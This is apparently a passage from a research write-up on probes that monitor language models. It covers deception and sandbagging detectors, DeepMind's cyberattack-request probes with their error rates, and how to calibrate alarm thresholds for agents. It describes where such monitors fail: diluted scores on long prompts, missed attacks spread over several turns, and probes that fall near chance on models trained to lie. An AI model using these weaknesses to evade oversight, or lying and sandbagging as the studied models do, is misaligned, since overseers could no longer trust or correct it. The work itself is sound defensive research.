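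Restricting the probe to those 19 components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The confirmation dataset was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it. On the two harder datasets, the selected components beat the 19 components with the most variance, so the improvement did not come only from using fewer dimensions. A comparison with many random sets of 19 components would be a stronger control, especially since the role-play data had only 59 honest examples.

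Both methods need further tests on unseen data, but the evidence supports using them to supplement better negatives. Neither can remove a confound that lies along the directions it keeps. If every deceptive character also sounds evasive, an honest but evasive answer will still look deceptive after the projection. Matched negatives could train the probe to distinguish evasiveness from deception, if the retained directions can represent the difference.

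### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests had the advantage of real traffic and expert labels. For harmless training examples, Kramár and colleagues used ordinary user traffic and hard negatives, which are legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a historical breach happened. They also used conversations that discussed security over several turns without becoming malicious.

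The training, validation and test data came from deliberately different distributions, to reveal failures that a random split of one dataset would miss. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding, but all of the ordinary test prompts did. Long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, appeared only in the test data.

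They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted sum of error rates on the validation data, with the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The validation data contained no hard negatives or long prompts, so the thresholds depended only on short ordinary traffic and short attacks. The table gives error rates on the test data for six probes. The overall error weights ordinary traffic most heavily.

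| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.04% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
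| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |

Long prompts can make a probe miss attacks or flag harmless text, depending on how it combines token scores. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the attack. A 100-token request that adds 10 to the score of each of its tokens raises the average over 900,000 tokens by only about 0.001. MultiMax instead uses the highest-scoring tokens, but the highest score rises with length even in harmless text. For comparison, the largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.2, while the largest of 900,000 is about 4.8. A threshold that rarely flags short harmless prompts can therefore flag most long ones.

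The selected probe scores each window of ten tokens using learned weights, then takes the highest score. It nearly matched the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on short prompts. A better design can therefore make up for some missing training data. The design helped less with attacks spread over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these, even though its training data included such attacks.

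Another remedy for MultiMax may be to set its threshold using ordinary long prompts. It missed no long attacks at its existing threshold, so there may be room to raise the threshold for inputs of that length. Confirming this would require knowing how much higher the attacks scored than the harmless prompts, which we can't work out from the error rates alone.

### Ranking errors and threshold errors

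When a probe scores a harmless input above a harmful one, any threshold that catches the harmful input also flags the harmless one. Fixing this ranking error requires changing the probe, usually by training it on labeled negatives that share the misleading feature. If the probe gives low scores to a whole type of attack or lie, the training data may also need new positives.

In a threshold error, the scores are in the right order but the threshold is in the wrong place. This happens when a new kind of input raises or lowers all the scores together. The threshold can be reset using ordinary traffic from where the probe will run. This traffic needs no labels if attacks are very rare in it. Otherwise, the threshold can end up too high. For example, if 2% of the traffic is attacks and they have the highest scores, a threshold that flags 1% of the traffic will miss half of the attacks.

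The tests on models trained to lie appear to show both errors. Cooney and colleagues set the Goldowsky-Dill probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of responses to Alpaca instructions. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, which is close to chance. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of up to about 0.68. A better threshold might therefore recover around half of the loss, with the rest coming from worse ranking.

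The probe that uses the follow-up question "did you lie?" had the same median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, but a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so its advantage seems to come mostly from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues also set this threshold on Alpaca, but they added the follow-up question to every response. This made the Alpaca data more like the inputs they used the probe on, which may be why the threshold transferred better.

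A probe's measured performance also depends on whether its threshold is set using scores for individual tokens or for whole responses. When Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the Goldowsky-Dill probe, they found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores, although the probe judges a response by its average score. After they corrected this, the share of role-played lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The drop may have occurred because short responses with high scores contribute few tokens to the pool, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens.

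A similar mismatch arises when an agent takes many steps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false alarm rate per step becomes about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). An operator who wants to limit how many harmless tasks are interrupted should therefore use the highest score from each harmless task to set the threshold.

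Gao tested probes on a Qwen2.5 agent in AgentDojo and counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail this way. If 6% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.94, but the probe catches no attacks at any threshold with a 5% false alarm rate. In that situation, the most useful new negatives are the harmless inputs with the highest scores. For other probes in Gao's study, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms led to false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

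Inputs used as training negatives should not also set the threshold, because the probe has learned to give them low scores. The threshold needs fresh data, and strict limits need a lot of it. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If the true false alarm rate at some threshold is α, the chance that all m cases fall below it is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

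m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

A 5% limit requires 59 cases, and a 1% limit requires 299. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. The formula also applies only if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. A thousand ordinary chats would be enough for a 1% limit, but that limit might not hold for prompts that contain an entire code repository.
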